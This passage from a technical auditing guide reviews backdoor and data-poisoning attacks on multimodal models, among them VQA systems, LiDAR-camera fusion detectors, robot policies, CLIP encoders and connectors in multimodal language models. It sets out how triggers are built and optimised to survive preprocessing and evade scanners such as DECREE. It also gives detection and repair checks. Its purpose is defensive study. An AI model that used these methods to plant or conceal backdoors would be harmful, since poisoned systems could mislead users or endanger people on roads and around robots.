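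Single-trigger samples also affect what a data review can find. At 1% poisoning, only about one training sample in 300 had a wrong answer, because the other altered samples kept their correct answers. If a reviewer finds a few mislabelled samples with both an odd word and an odd mark, also finding correctly labelled samples with only one of the two would be good evidence that someone intended a joint trigger.

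### How far the VQA result carries over

Solid patches were sensitive to position. When Walmer and colleagues placed the magenta patch at random positions instead of in the centre, ASR fell from 78.5% to 71.4% and question-only ASR rose from 22.7% to 36.8%. The best optimised patch worked equally well in any position. Size mattered for both kinds of patch. Halving the patch's side from 10% to 5% of the picture's shorter dimension cut the optimised patch's ASR from 98.3% to 79.9%. Cutting the poisoned share to 0.1% lowered it less, to 91.1%.

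Across four detectors, the attacks mostly grew stronger as the detector got larger, but they weakened on X-152++, the most elaborate one. X-152++ differs from the previous detector in several ways, and the researchers don't know which of them matters.

Walmer and colleagues released TrojVQA, a collection of 840 models, to help others develop defences. It has 240 clean models, 240 with joint triggers and 360 with a single trigger, built from ten VQA designs and the four detectors. Average ASR for the joint triggers was 91.8% with optimised patches and 77.2% with solid ones, so the 98% that the best patch achieved on one small model shouldn't be taken as typical.

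An auditor can use TrojVQA to test detection methods, including ones that try to reconstruct both parts of a joint trigger, on models already known to be clean or poisoned. In a first attempt, the researchers trained simple classifiers to separate the two groups by the distribution of weights in the final layer, but the results were close to chance (an AUC of 0.53 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance). Some individual designs scored much higher, though on a tenth as many models. A method that does well on TrojVQA would still need a separate test on a LLaVA-type model, which has no object detector to filter the image.

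### Camera pixels that never reach the LiDAR points

In a self-driving car, alignment can remove even more of an image trigger. A LiDAR scan is a cloud of points, each with a position in three dimensions. Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadFusion*, studied systems that add camera information to these points before drawing a 3D box around each vehicle. The process has three steps:

1. **Projection.** The system calculates where each LiDAR point would appear in the camera image. In the standard camera model, a point at sideways position $X$, height $Y$ and forward distance $Z$ lands at pixel $u = fX/Z + c_x$, $v = fY/Z + c_y$, where $f$ is the focal length and $(c_x, c_y)$ the centre of the image.
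2. **Feature extraction.** A neural network turns the camera image into a grid of features.
3. **Look-up.** For each LiDAR point, the system reads the image features at $(u, v)$ and attaches them to the point. It drops image features where no point landed.

The look-up makes an image trigger sparse. In a patch of 15 by 15 pixels, usually only 25 to 35 of the 225 pixels coincided with a LiDAR point, and sometimes none did. That was after the researchers had deliberately put the patch where points were dense. (Counting pixels is a simplification, since each image feature also reflects the pixels around it.)

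The look-up also makes the trigger inconsistent, because the points land on different pixels in every frame. If a patch is half red and half white, one frame may pick up mostly red pixels and the next mostly white ones, so the model gets a varying signal both in training and on the road.

*BadFusion*'s trigger is designed to handle both problems. It sits where LiDAR points cluster, and it is one solid colour, so it matters much less which pixels the look-up selects. An attacker at the roadside can't read the victim's LiDAR, so *BadFusion* trains a second network to guess the dense area from the camera image. On one fusion model, MVX-Net, ASR was only slightly lower with the guessed area (95.3%) than with the real LiDAR data (96.7%).

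They compared the trigger with three ordinary image attacks on KITTI, a public set of street scenes. Each attack poisoned 15% of the training data to make the system draw too small a box around a car. They measured detection accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), which scores the predicted boxes against the true ones, with 100% being the best.

| Fusion model (mAP without poisoning) | Attack | ASR | mAP, clean inputs | mAP, triggered inputs |
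|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net (93.8%) | Three ordinary attacks | 39.3–49.5% | 18.9–65.0% | 21.1–48.2% |
| MVX-Net | *BadFusion* | 95.3% | 88.7% | 3.1% |
| Focals Conv-F (94.8%) | Three ordinary attacks | 5.5–7.9% | 93.8–96.4% | 93.2–95.0% |
| Focals Conv-F | *BadFusion* | 90.5% | 95.1% | 28.0% |
| EPNet (94.4%) | BadDet | 5.9% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| EPNet | OptimizedTrigger and UntarOD | 92.0–95.5% | 95.3–95.4% | 6.9–12.9% |
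| EPNet | *BadFusion* | 92.4% | 95.7% | 8.3% |

Focals Conv-F gives the clearest comparison. The ordinary triggers did almost nothing, and the adapted one worked nine times out of ten.

According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, MVX-Net models subjected to ordinary attacks produced small boxes whether or not the trigger was present, so their ASR of 39% to 49% does not indicate a partly working backdoor. Producing these boxes on clean inputs also made accuracy collapse, and the models would have failed any acceptance test.

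On EPNet, two of the three ordinary attacks worked as well as *BadFusion* did. EPNet reads image features by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of neighbouring grid positions, so a LiDAR point that lands just beside the patch can still pick up some of it. The researchers believe this is why the protection failed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the third attack, BadDet, still failed on EPNet. Still, a developer who changes the sampling method to improve accuracy might weaken the system's protection without noticing.

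The study has limits. A share of 15% is far more than the 1% used against the VQA models. The researchers evaluated only cars that KITTI rates as easy to detect, and they added every trigger digitally. They report that the attack can fail when too few LiDAR points fall on the patch, and that when two cars overlap in the image, a patch on one can shrink or remove the box around the other.

### Optimising a trigger across colour and thermal images

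Matched colour and thermal images raise a different problem, because a pattern that stands out in one may mean nothing in the other. In *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked EAEFNet, a model that gives every pixel in a street scene a class such as road, person or car. They wanted the model to mislabel one marked car but no others.

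They first used a static trigger, a cartoon picture pasted into the colour image and, in greyscale, into the thermal image. They then replaced it with a colour texture and a black-and-white grid, optimised together against a clean copy of the model. ASR here is the share of the marked car's pixels that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

| Poisoning rate | FMB dataset, static | FMB, optimised | MFNet dataset, static | MFNet, optimised |
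|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.1% | 68.5% | 31.2% | 39.1% |
| 2% | 53.8% | 77.1% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 5% | 65.5% | 86.6% | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| 10% | 79.2% | 87.5% | 88.9% | 86.0% |
| 15% | 80.1% | 89.1% | 87.2% | 86.8% |

Optimisation helped most when there were few poisoned samples. On FMB, it doubled the success rate at a 1% poisoning rate. On MFNet, the gain was much smaller, and the plain cartoon did slightly better at poisoning rates of 10% and above. With enough examples, a model seems able to learn even an unsuitable trigger.

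It is unclear how much of the gain came from optimising the two images together. The comparison doesn't include a pair of triggers optimised separately, so the improvement on FMB might come mostly from a better colour texture. Jiao and colleagues found that the colour texture dominated when they varied the transparency of each part. They never removed either part completely, so there is no evidence that the backdoor needs both.

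The optimised trigger had an ASR of 9.0% even on a model with no poisoning, so an auditor who tests a suspected trigger on a clean copy may see a small effect instead of none. Poisoning also lowered the model's mean intersection over union (a measure of how well predicted regions overlap the true ones) on clean FMB images from 49.8% to about 45%. The researchers call the scores stable, but an auditor might notice a drop of that size when comparing the model with a trusted one trained on the same data. The researchers also argue that someone could build the thermal grid from simple heating or cooling materials, but they report only digital tests.

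### Tests on real roads, vehicles and robots

*FIGhost* (2025), a study of fluorescent-ink attacks on traffic-sign recognition, argues that digital triggers transfer poorly to the physical world. Lighting, distance and angle degrade a trigger as a camera or LiDAR captures it, before any software runs.

*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025), by much of the *BadFusion* group, measured this loss for LiDAR. The researchers fixed a plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign to a real car and recorded about 500 matched camera and LiDAR samples. Two earlier LiDAR attacks, adapted to use the same sign, had success rates between 34% and 50% on three LiDAR-only detectors. The *MOBA* attack, which models how the plate's surface reflects laser light, reached 90% to 94%. Similar-looking paper signs worked only about half the time, so an auditor can't tell from a photograph of a suspicious object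 what the LiDAR will record.

When the researchers left the camera image unaltered in training, their attack on MVX-Net succeeded 95.9% of the time and *BadFusion* 63.3%. They had adapted *BadFusion* to add a LiDAR trigger, so this is not a physical test of the published attack. The reflection model may also matter less than the researchers suggest, because the digital trigger still succeeded 91.8% of the time when they gave it random reflection values. The success rates for MVX-Net all match whole numbers out of 49, so the difference between 91.8% and 95.9% could be just two cases.

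Image triggers have also worked on real roads. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports that a traffic cone activated a backdoor in four driving scenarios, under various angles and conditions. The system used only a camera, so this trigger did not have to survive alignment with LiDAR.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a typed instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In simulation, *BadVLA* (2025) used a red mug as a trigger and made the robot fail more than 93% of the time on every set of tasks. Making the trigger smaller reduced the failure rate only slightly. Vision encoders already represent everyday objects like mugs well, which may be why the trigger remains so effective.

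*FlowHijack* (2026), which demonstrates its triggers in simulation and on a real Franka arm, reports that such models are often vision-dominant and respond less to subtle changes in the text. This is the opposite of the VQA result, so an auditor shouldn't assume text is always the easier route. *AttackVLA* (2025) combines a physical object with a phrase in the instruction and tests the pair on real robots. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also aims for a joint trigger, combining graffiti in the scene with mixed-language text.

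Some newer triggers avoid the image pipeline. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) puts the trigger in the joint readings that a robot's policy uses to locate its arm, and supplies the same false reading at every step, wherever the arm really is. Resizing and detection therefore don't affect the trigger. An auditor can look for the false reading by comparing what the policy received with what the joint sensors measured. *StepTrigger* (2026) uses the contact state of a legged robot as its trigger.

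In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is the way nearby cars move. A pattern of movement doesn't depend on particular pixels, so blurring or compressing the image would probably leave it intact. The attackers also train the agent on negative examples so that only the exact movements activate the backdoor, much as Walmer and colleagues did with single triggers. *BadDreamer* (2026) poisons a model that predicts the next few seconds of video, so that a yellow delivery rider disappears from its predictions. The faulty prediction then goes to the module that chooses the car's path, but the attacker never touched that module, so an auditor who tested only it would find nothing wrong.

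### Protections that failed

*BadFusion* describes the alignment step as a strong built-in defence against image triggers, but its results support this only for ordinary triggers and certain ways of reading the image features. The frozen detector in VQA systems gave weaker protection. Even solid patches worked about three times in four when the trigger word was present, and optimised patches removed most of the remaining protection.

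Ordinary image degradation did not stop the attack either. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested *BadFusion* on MVX-Net with random noise added to the camera images, then with JPEG compression at 60% quality, and ASR stayed at about 95% in both tests. This fits the explanation of why the trigger survives alignment, since a block of solid colour looks much the same after noise or compression.

A second sensor may not help either. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malicious code hidden in the LiDAR sensor of a deployed autonomous vehicle that also had cameras. An attacker activated the code from about 100 feet away. In one test the LiDAR went into an error state and the vehicle stopped, although the camera showed a clear road. The researchers suggest that the fusion software relies heavily on LiDAR for nearby obstacles, but this is a guess from the vehicle's behaviour because they did not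 inspect the software. The malicious code is in the sensor rather than the model, so inspecting the model's training data or weights would not find it.

Triggers designed without physical conditions in mind work less well in the physical world, as in the LiDAR attacks whose success rates stayed below 50%. This protection has held up best, but an auditor can count it only if the attackers in the threat model cannot submit files directly.

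### Trigger survival checks

The simplest check is to run the same input with and without a trigger and compare the features after each step. Let $d_k(x)$ be the difference between the two sets of features after step $k$. Its size shows how much of the trigger is left. To judge the size, the auditor needs a harmless change for comparison, such as a plain grey square in the same place:

$$S_k = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert d_k(x) \rVert \text{ for the trigger}}{\text{average of } \lVert d_k(x) \rVert \text{ for the grey square}}$$

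To measure consistency separately, the auditor can take the difference vectors from many inputs and average the cosine similarity between pairs of them. The average is close to 1 if the trigger shifts the features in the same direction every time and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. In *BadFusion*'s terms, a sparse trigger should have a low $S_k$, and an inconsistent trigger should have a low average similarity. If a step outputs a list of objects or points, it is easier to count how many detections overlap the patch and share a label, or how many LiDAR points land on the patch.

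Neither number has a pass mark, because later layers can amplify a faint signal. A trigger that scores low still needs to be tested on the rest of the system. If a trigger scores high at one step and low at the next, the later step is weakening it, and the developer shouldn't change that step without retesting.

The choice of test trigger matters more than the formula. An auditor who tried only solid patches on a VQA system, or only multicoloured ones on Focals Conv-F, would have overestimated the protection. The test triggers should include a solid patch, a detailed pattern, a common object, and at least one pattern optimised to survive the system's own preprocessing. For the company's assistant, testers should check the triggers in photographs after resizing and in recordings after resampling, then make the next comparison at the encoder's output.

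**Position and size.** The auditor should test each trigger in several positions and at several sizes. Enlarging a suspected patch can make a backdoor easier to detect. A model that Chaturvedi and colleagues trained on 15-pixel patches shrank bounding boxes 90.1% of the time with a 10-pixel patch and 97.4% with a 30-pixel one. But a larger patch was slightly less effective at making cars disappear, so the auditor should try both larger and smaller patches.

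With LiDAR, distance also matters because the number of points on a flat object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A sign that returns 40 points at 10 metres returns about 10 at 20 metres and two or three at 40. The auditor can imitate a cheaper sensor by deleting some of the scan lines and repeating the test. If a trigger fails at one point density but works at another, a hardware upgrade may remove the protection.

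A physical test with a printed patch checks the route through the sensor, while a digital test with a pasted patch checks what happens if someone supplies the file directly, as any user of the company's assistant can. Physical tests alone could miss a pattern too fine to print, and digital tests alone can be wrong about materials, as the paper signs showed.

A test on a robot or vehicle also has to record what the system did, not only whether the task failed. *TMT* (2026), a study of runtime detection, shows three backdoored robots failing to put groceries in a basket. One moved away from the objects, another picked up a different box and carried it competently, and a third opened its gripper partway through. The third failure could easily be mistaken for an ordinary slip, so the auditor should repeat the run without the trigger and see whether the gripper still opens.

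## Checking shared encoders and connectors

After preprocessing, the input goes to the encoder and then, in most vision-language models, to the connector. Developers rarely build both parts. They often download a widely used encoder and keep it frozen, and they sometimes take the connector from a smaller supplier. A backdoor in either part can therefore reach systems whose developers never handled poisoned data.

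### How contrastive training links images and text

CLIP builds its shared embedding space by training an image encoder and a text encoder together. Contrastive training pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions. Let $s_{jk}$ be the cosine similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$ in a batch of $N$ pairs. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

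The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $j$ out of the $N$ in the batch, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $j$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the model separates close matches from distant ones. The loss does not measure whether a caption is true, so the model learns to treat any pair in the data as a match.

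Suppose an attacker puts a small patch on a photograph of a dog and captions it "a photo of a banana". In a two-dimensional space, let the dog caption be at $(1, 0)$ and the banana caption at $(0, 1)$. The photograph starts near the dog caption, with a similarity of 0.94 to "dog" and 0.34 to "banana". With $\tau = 0.5$, the model gives the banana caption a probability of 23%, so the loss on this pair is high. One training step of size 0.2 on the image's half of the loss, followed by rescaling to length 1, moves the photograph to $(0.70, 0.72)$, which is slightly closer to "banana" than to "dog".

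Real training changes the encoder's weights, so the embeddings of other images move too. One mislabelled dog photo makes little difference, because many correctly captioned dog photos offset it. But if the attacker puts the same patch on a few hundred different photographs, the patch is the only thing they share, and no clean image-caption pair weakens the link between the patch and bananas.

Training could also reduce the loss by moving the banana caption towards the photographs, which would leave the image encoder unharmed. Carlini and Terzis (2021) explain in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that varied captions prevent this, because learning one patch is easier than moving many captions. An auditor with the training data can therefore look for a mark that recurs across unrelated pictures whose captions all mention the same subject.

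### From the first CLIP attack to encoders in use

Carlini and Terzis were the first to poison a model of this kind. They altered 300 of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, a public set of captioned web images. The trained model then put pictures with the patch into the class the attacker chose about half the time. Three poisoned pairs were enough to make the model misclassify one particular picture in 40% of attempts.

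The number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the data, and Souly and colleagues reported a similar pattern in language models four years later. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack worked about equally well on datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs, but with 75 it weakened once the dataset exceeded a million. Larger models were easier to backdoor, although the largest had only about 30 million parameters.

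Carlini and Terzis also found a trace that an auditor can measure without knowing the attacker's target. Two unrelated pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.1. Once both carried the patch, it rose to 0.78. They express this as a backdoor z-score:

$$z=\frac{\text{mean similarity with the trigger}-\text{mean similarity without it}}{\text{standard deviation without it}}$$

Their printed formula divides by the variance, but the result they report, about five, fits only the standard deviation.

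Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, used a related trace to search the training data. They trained CLIP on the suspect data, drew random batches of 1,024 images and measured how far each image was from its nearest neighbours. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains on average only 0.1 poisoned images, so a triggered image usually has no similar neighbours and stands out. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the distance measure separated poisoned from clean samples with an AUC of at least 0.967 for every attack. With a vision transformer encoder, the AUC fell to 0.69 and 0.78 on two attacks, which had succeeded only 19% and 36% of the time.

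When they ranked Conceptual Captions this way, they found a backdoor that nobody had planted. Similar pictures of a birthday cake appeared 798 times with the same caption. They then searched for a pattern that would make a model treat any picture as the cake, and found one in an encoder released by the open-source project OpenCLIP. Pasted onto ordinary test pictures, it worked 98.9% of the time. A high success rate is weak evidence, because an optimised pattern can also work on a clean encoder, and the main results include no comparison with a pattern optimised for an ordinary caption. The stronger evidence is that the search produced a recognisable cake pattern in two separately trained models. An auditor who finds such a trigger should not assume that anyone planted it.

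A backdoor in CLIP doesn't affect every system built on it equally. Carlini and Terzis found that a poisoned encoder could fail when it classified images by comparing them with captions, yet work normally when a developer trained a new classifier on its features. Vision-language models instead take detailed features from inside the encoder, sometimes more than 40,000 numbers per image, whereas the space shared by images and text may have 512 dimensions.

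Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested whether Carlini and Terzis's method could make any triggered picture resemble one chosen image. Average similarity to the chosen image barely rose, from 0.120 to 0.126 on one CLIP encoder and from 0.232 to 0.265 on another. Liu and Zhang's own attack, BadVision, fine-tunes the encoder directly, as a malicious supplier could. Given a triggered picture, the language model describes the chosen image instead of the real one and stays consistent through a conversation. The paper reports a success rate above 99%. Every model that keeps this encoder frozen inherits the backdoor.

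BadVision also weakens a common check, the encoder scanner DECREE. DECREE looks for a faint pattern that makes many different pictures produce similar features, which is easier to find in a backdoored encoder. Liu and Zhang train their encoder to ignore every pattern except the exact trigger, and report that leading detectors fail on it. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is safe if its supplier knew which scanner the customer would use. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) proposes a newer detector for pretrained vision encoders.

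BadVision's trigger is faint noise, optimised on the clean encoder before backdoor training begins. Like the optimised colour-and-thermal trigger, it may therefore have some effect on a clean encoder, so an auditor should compare the size of its effect on the suspect encoder and on a clean one.

### BadCM: poisoned images, wrong text

Cross-modal retrieval uses a query in one modality to search a database in another, such as using an X-ray to find reports of similar cases. In *BadCM*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in such systems through one modality at a time. An image containing a trigger retrieved text from a category the attacker had chosen, and a sentence containing a trigger retrieved the wrong images.

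*BadCM* puts its trigger in the parts of the input that matter most for matching. It finds them by hiding one object or word at a time and measuring how much less closely the image and text match. It then adds faint noise to the important objects or replaces important words with near-synonyms. A retrieval model already attends to these parts, so the trigger is less likely to get lost and is also harder to see. Februus, a defence that paints over the region with the most influence on the output, cut the score of an ordinary patch attack to 21.0%, but *BadCM* still scored 71.2%.

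| Poisoned and triggered modality | Retrieved modality | Attack score, MS-COCO | Attack score, IAPR-TC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Text | 71.6% | 67.6% |
| Text | Image | 65.0% | 61.3% |

Poisoning hardly changed performance on clean queries. On MS-COCO (a set of captioned everyday photographs), performance was 88.0% after either kind of poisoning, compared with 88.1% without.

The paper calls the attack score ASR, but it is a targeted mean average precision, which rises as items from the attacker's category rank nearer the top. If items from that category appear only at ranks 1, 2 and 4, average precision is $(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 92\%$. A score of 71.6% therefore does not mean that 71.6% of queries failed. A random ranking would score about 20% if a fifth of the database belonged to the category. The paper gives no score for the unpoisoned model, so the size of the backdoor's effect is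 unknown.

*BadCM* shows that a review of the retrieved modality can miss a backdoor. With poisoned images, every sentence in the training set was authentic, but the system still returned the wrong ones. An auditor therefore has to run triggered queries in both directions, image-to-text and text-to-image. *BadCM* attacked supervised retrieval models, which learn from category labels, and changed the labels on 5% of the samples, so its results don't show how easily the same triggers would work on CLIP.

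*BadCM* also works with a joint trigger in visual question answering. It succeeded 77% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and the chosen answer. Walmer and colleagues' visible trigger succeeded at least 98% of the time on the same models.

### A backdoor in the connector

In *BadCM*, the trigger is in the modality the attacker poisoned. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) claims that a connector poisoned with one modality can respond to triggers in another.

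In this threat model, the attacker supplies only the connector. The customer gets the encoder and the language model from their official sources and keeps both frozen. Both are public, so the attacker can test the attack on copies. The customer may even switch off the poisoned modality, so an assistant that accepts only sound could still contain a connector poisoned with pictures.

The supplier starts with one sample, such as a picture, and makes 49 variants by cropping, blurring and similar changes. It trains the connector so that all 50 make the language model write "This is a backdoor". It also trains on 450 clean samples, and penalises the connector for changing its output on those samples or moving its weights far from the original. After training, the 50 poisoned samples are close together in the language model's input space. This cluster is the malicious region, and its average gives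 the attacker a target.

Before any alteration, inputs from other modalities had an average cosine similarity to the target of only 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the pair of modalities. The attacker alters an input, such as a recording, in many small steps, each chosen to bring the connector's output closer to the target. This raised the similarity to at least 0.95 for every pair. The attacker then submits the altered input with the prompt used during poisoning.

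Wang and colleagues tested three systems. PandaGPT and NExT-GPT pass several modalities through ImageBind, which encodes them in one shared space, and then through a simple connector. ChatBridge's connector uses a separate set of learned queries for each modality. The table gives the share of answers that contained the whole target phrase at the largest alteration allowed.

| System | Poisoned modality | Altered image | Altered audio | Altered text |
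|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | Image | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| PandaGPT | Audio | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| NExT-GPT | Image | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| NExT-GPT | Audio | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ChatBridge | Image | 100% | 61.0% | – |
| ChatBridge | Audio | 89.0% | 100% | – |

ChatBridge has no text results because its text goes straight to the language model. The company's assistant works the same way, so this trigger could not reach its connector through a typed question.

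In the tests behind these figures, only the altered images were in a form that a user could upload. For text, the researchers directly altered ImageBind's embedding of a sentence, and they acknowledge that this doesn't produce text anyone could type. For audio, they altered processed features, so the results don't show that a playable recording would work.

The images also needed fairly large changes to activate backdoors planted through audio or text. The largest setting let each pixel change by up to 12.5% of the full brightness range. At a quarter of that limit, images activated PandaGPT's audio-planted backdoor only 1.5% of the time and its text-planted backdoor 14.5% of the time. The image-planted backdoor still responded to 92.5% of altered images.

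The ChatBridge figures may be less precise than the paper implies. The paper reports 3,000 samples per setting, but every ChatBridge rate is a whole percentage, which is very unlikely with that many samples. If the rates came from only 100 samples, the 61% could easily be off by ten points.

The poisoned PandaGPT connectors never produced the target phrase on clean inputs. The introduction reports up to a 1.4% loss of normal performance, but the captioning scores show no loss. These scores would miss some damage. For example, BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human-written captions, was below 0.01 out of 1 on audio, so it had almost no room to fall.

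Wang and colleagues also describe the change in weights as small. The cosine similarity between poisoned and clean weights was 0.998 for the image backdoor and above 0.97 for the audio and text backdoors. But relative to the overall size of the weights, the change was 6.4% for image, 23.8% for audio and 21.4% for text. A cosine similarity of 0.97 therefore does not rule out a change almost a quarter the size of the weights.

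### How much of the attack is a backdoor

Attackers also make adversarial examples by altering an input step by step until a model gives a chosen answer, and these need no poisoned connector. Wang and colleagues compared a clean connector with an image-poisoned one in PandaGPT. When they optimised inputs against the clean connector, they obtained the target phrase from 81.5% of images, 98.5% of audio inputs and 99.2% of text embeddings. With the poisoned connector, the rates were 99.5%, 99.2% and 99.4%.

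The backdoor therefore added 18 points for images but less than one point for audio and text. In this comparison, the evidence for the cross-modal part of the claim comes from audio and text, where the attacker could do almost as well without a backdoor. When the connector was poisoned with audio, altered images succeeded only 74.5% of the time, worse than on the clean connector.

The two attacks are so close because the language model is frozen. Its answer depends only on the prompt and the vectors it receives. If a certain set of vectors makes it write "This is a backdoor", it will do so whichever connector produced them. The language model therefore has this weakness before the connector is poisoned. Poisoning trains the connector to map certain inputs to those vectors and gives the attacker a known target.

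That still has some value to an attacker. Once it has the target, it can alter new inputs using only the encoder and connector, without running the much larger language model. The original 50 samples should also work as an ordinary backdoor, producing the phrase with no optimisation, because the supplier trained the connector on exactly those samples.

The paper's comparison attacks give better evidence that a connector can hold an ordinary backdoor. The researchers planted several fixed image triggers in the same connector, using the same data and amount of compute. A patch worked 66.8% of the time, a blended pattern 70.8%, and TrojVLM's method 39.0%. None of these needed a new optimisation for each image.

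The experiment that would settle the question is missing. The paper does not report what its altered inputs do when someone submits them unchanged to a clean connector. An auditor with a clean replacement can run this test and then optimise new inputs against the replacement:

| Altered inputs on the supplied connector | Same inputs on the clean connector | New inputs optimised for the clean connector | Interpretation |
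|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Fail | Fail | The supplied connector gives the attacker a new capability |
| Succeed | Fail | Succeed | The inputs depend on the supplied connector, but an attacker could manage without it |
| Succeed | Succeed | Succeed | The inputs are adversarial examples that work on both |

Based on the PandaGPT results, audio already belongs in the second or third row. The prompt needs a separate test because Wang and colleagues always used the matching prompt and report no results with other prompts.

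*Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack in which the language model already has a backdoor that responds to a certain word. An attacker who knows the word and has the model's weights alters an image until one of its visual tokens matches the word's embedding. The typed question contains no trigger, and neither the encoder nor the connector is poisoned.

They tested LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma models, and report that this works better than optimising an image for the target answer directly. If so, the existing backdoor gives the attacker an advantage. They also report that the attack success rate improved by "up to 330%" on one Gemma model, but this relative figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. In the company's assistant, a filter that blocks a known trigger word in typed questions would not block an image altered this way.

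### Defences against the poisoned connector

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to repair the image-poisoned PandaGPT connector: continuing its training on clean data (fine-tuning) and removing parts that seemed inactive or suspicious (pruning). They measured normal performance with SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in human-written captions. The score before repair was 0.185.

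| Repair | ASR, image | ASR, audio | ASR, text | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.188 |
| Fine-tuning, 20 epochs | 81.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.188 |
| Pruning 30% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.171 |
| Pruning 40% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 0.165 |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning is not enough to remove the backdoor, but their comparison with a clean connector makes this less certain. After 20 epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning, altered images succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% for images optimised against a connector that was never poisoned. The audio and text rates were also close to those for the clean connector. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers optimised the inputs again after each repair. If they did, fine-tuning may have removed the backdoor and left only the ordinary weakness to adversarial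 examples.

Pruning 40% of the connector had by far the largest effect. It lowered SPICE by 0.020, or about 11%, which some customers might accept. But the effect changed so sharply between 30% and 40% that it is hard to choose a safe setting for a different connector, especially without a known trigger to test.

An auditor can count filtering the image before it reaches the encoder as protection only against attackers who don't know about the filter. JPEG compression at 75% quality cut ASR to zero and lowered SPICE by only 0.006. This attack depends on fine detail that compression destroys, unlike the solid-colour patch from *BadFusion*, which survived compression. But when the researchers included compression in their optimisation, ASR went back up to 93.0%. Blurring and reducing the number of colours also failed once the attacker allowed for them, with ASR between 97.0% and 99.0%.

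### Where a small component came from

The company's system map should cover the connector as fully as the encoder, even if the connector is small. The one in LLaVA-1.5 has about 21 million parameters, under 1% of the number in the language model. The map should also list the exact versions of the encoder and language model the connector was made for. The supplier should list which modalities it used in training, because the auditor will need that list for testing.

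If the supplier started from a published connector, the auditor should get the original and compare its weights with the supplier's. Cosine similarity alone is a poor measure, as the figure of 0.97 showed. The relative size of the change is more informative, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, so a large difference is a reason to ask how the supplier modified the connector.

Without the original, comparing weights is unlikely to help. Two honest suppliers who start training from different random values can produce connectors that do the same job with very different weights.

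### Retraining the connector on trusted data

A connector is also practical to replace because it is small. LLaVA-1.5 used about 0.6 million examples to pretrain its connector and another 0.7 million for instruction tuning. The company could train its own connector on trusted data, with the same frozen encoder and the original language model. If the new one performs well enough, the simplest course is to use it instead of the supplier's. This removes a backdoor that exists only in the supplied connector, even if nobody finds the trigger, but it won't remove one in the encoder or the language model.

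If the company wants to keep the supplied connector, it can use the replacement as a reference for testing. The auditor can give both connectors test triggers and any inputs that have already caused strange answers, then look at the cases where only the supplied one misbehaves. This is more useful than comparing them on ordinary inputs, where matching answers would prove little.

The auditor can also choose a list of harmful answers and measure how much an input must be altered before each connector produces them. The limit on the alteration should start small, because a backdoored connector may need a much smaller alteration than a clean one. At PandaGPT's largest setting, altered audio succeeded about 99% of the time on both the clean and the poisoned connector, so a test there could not have told them apart. Wang and colleagues don't report the clean connector's results at smaller limits,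 so nobody knows how well this test would work. It also depends on guessing an answer close to the one the attacker chose.

An encoder is much more expensive to retrain than a connector, so the auditor can instead compare it with an independently trained encoder of similar design. The auditor can calculate the backdoor z-score on both encoders for each suspected trigger, using a plain grey square as the harmless comparison. The calculation should use the features that the connector reads, since an attack may change those features while leaving CLIP's final embedding almost unchanged, or the reverse. If the encoder fails and the company can't replace it, the remaining option is a repair method such as CleanCLIP.

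### Testing every modality the component accepts

Auditors should test every modality that the encoder and connector can process, even if the product's interface offers fewer. PandaGPT, for example, supports six modalities, and its connector can process features from any of them, regardless of which ones its supplier used in training. Auditors should therefore test audio even if a supplier says it trained only on images.

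For the company's assistant, the auditor should test pictures and recordings through the connector, then typed questions through the language model alone. If the company later stops accepting pictures, it should remove the encoder's image branch as well as the upload button. This keeps pictures from being processed even if another part of the software still accepts image files, but it doesn't remove any backdoor in the connector.

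Tests should use inputs a real user could submit, such as a saved image file, a playable recording or typed text. Tests that alter features or embeddings directly are still useful because they show whether a harmful region can be reached. The auditor should report these separately, since a success may not correspond to any real input.

Auditors also need to run each suspicious input with several different prompts. If the strange answer appears with only one wording, the backdoor may have a joint trigger, which requires both the input and that wording.

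## Checking the fusion layers and the decision rule

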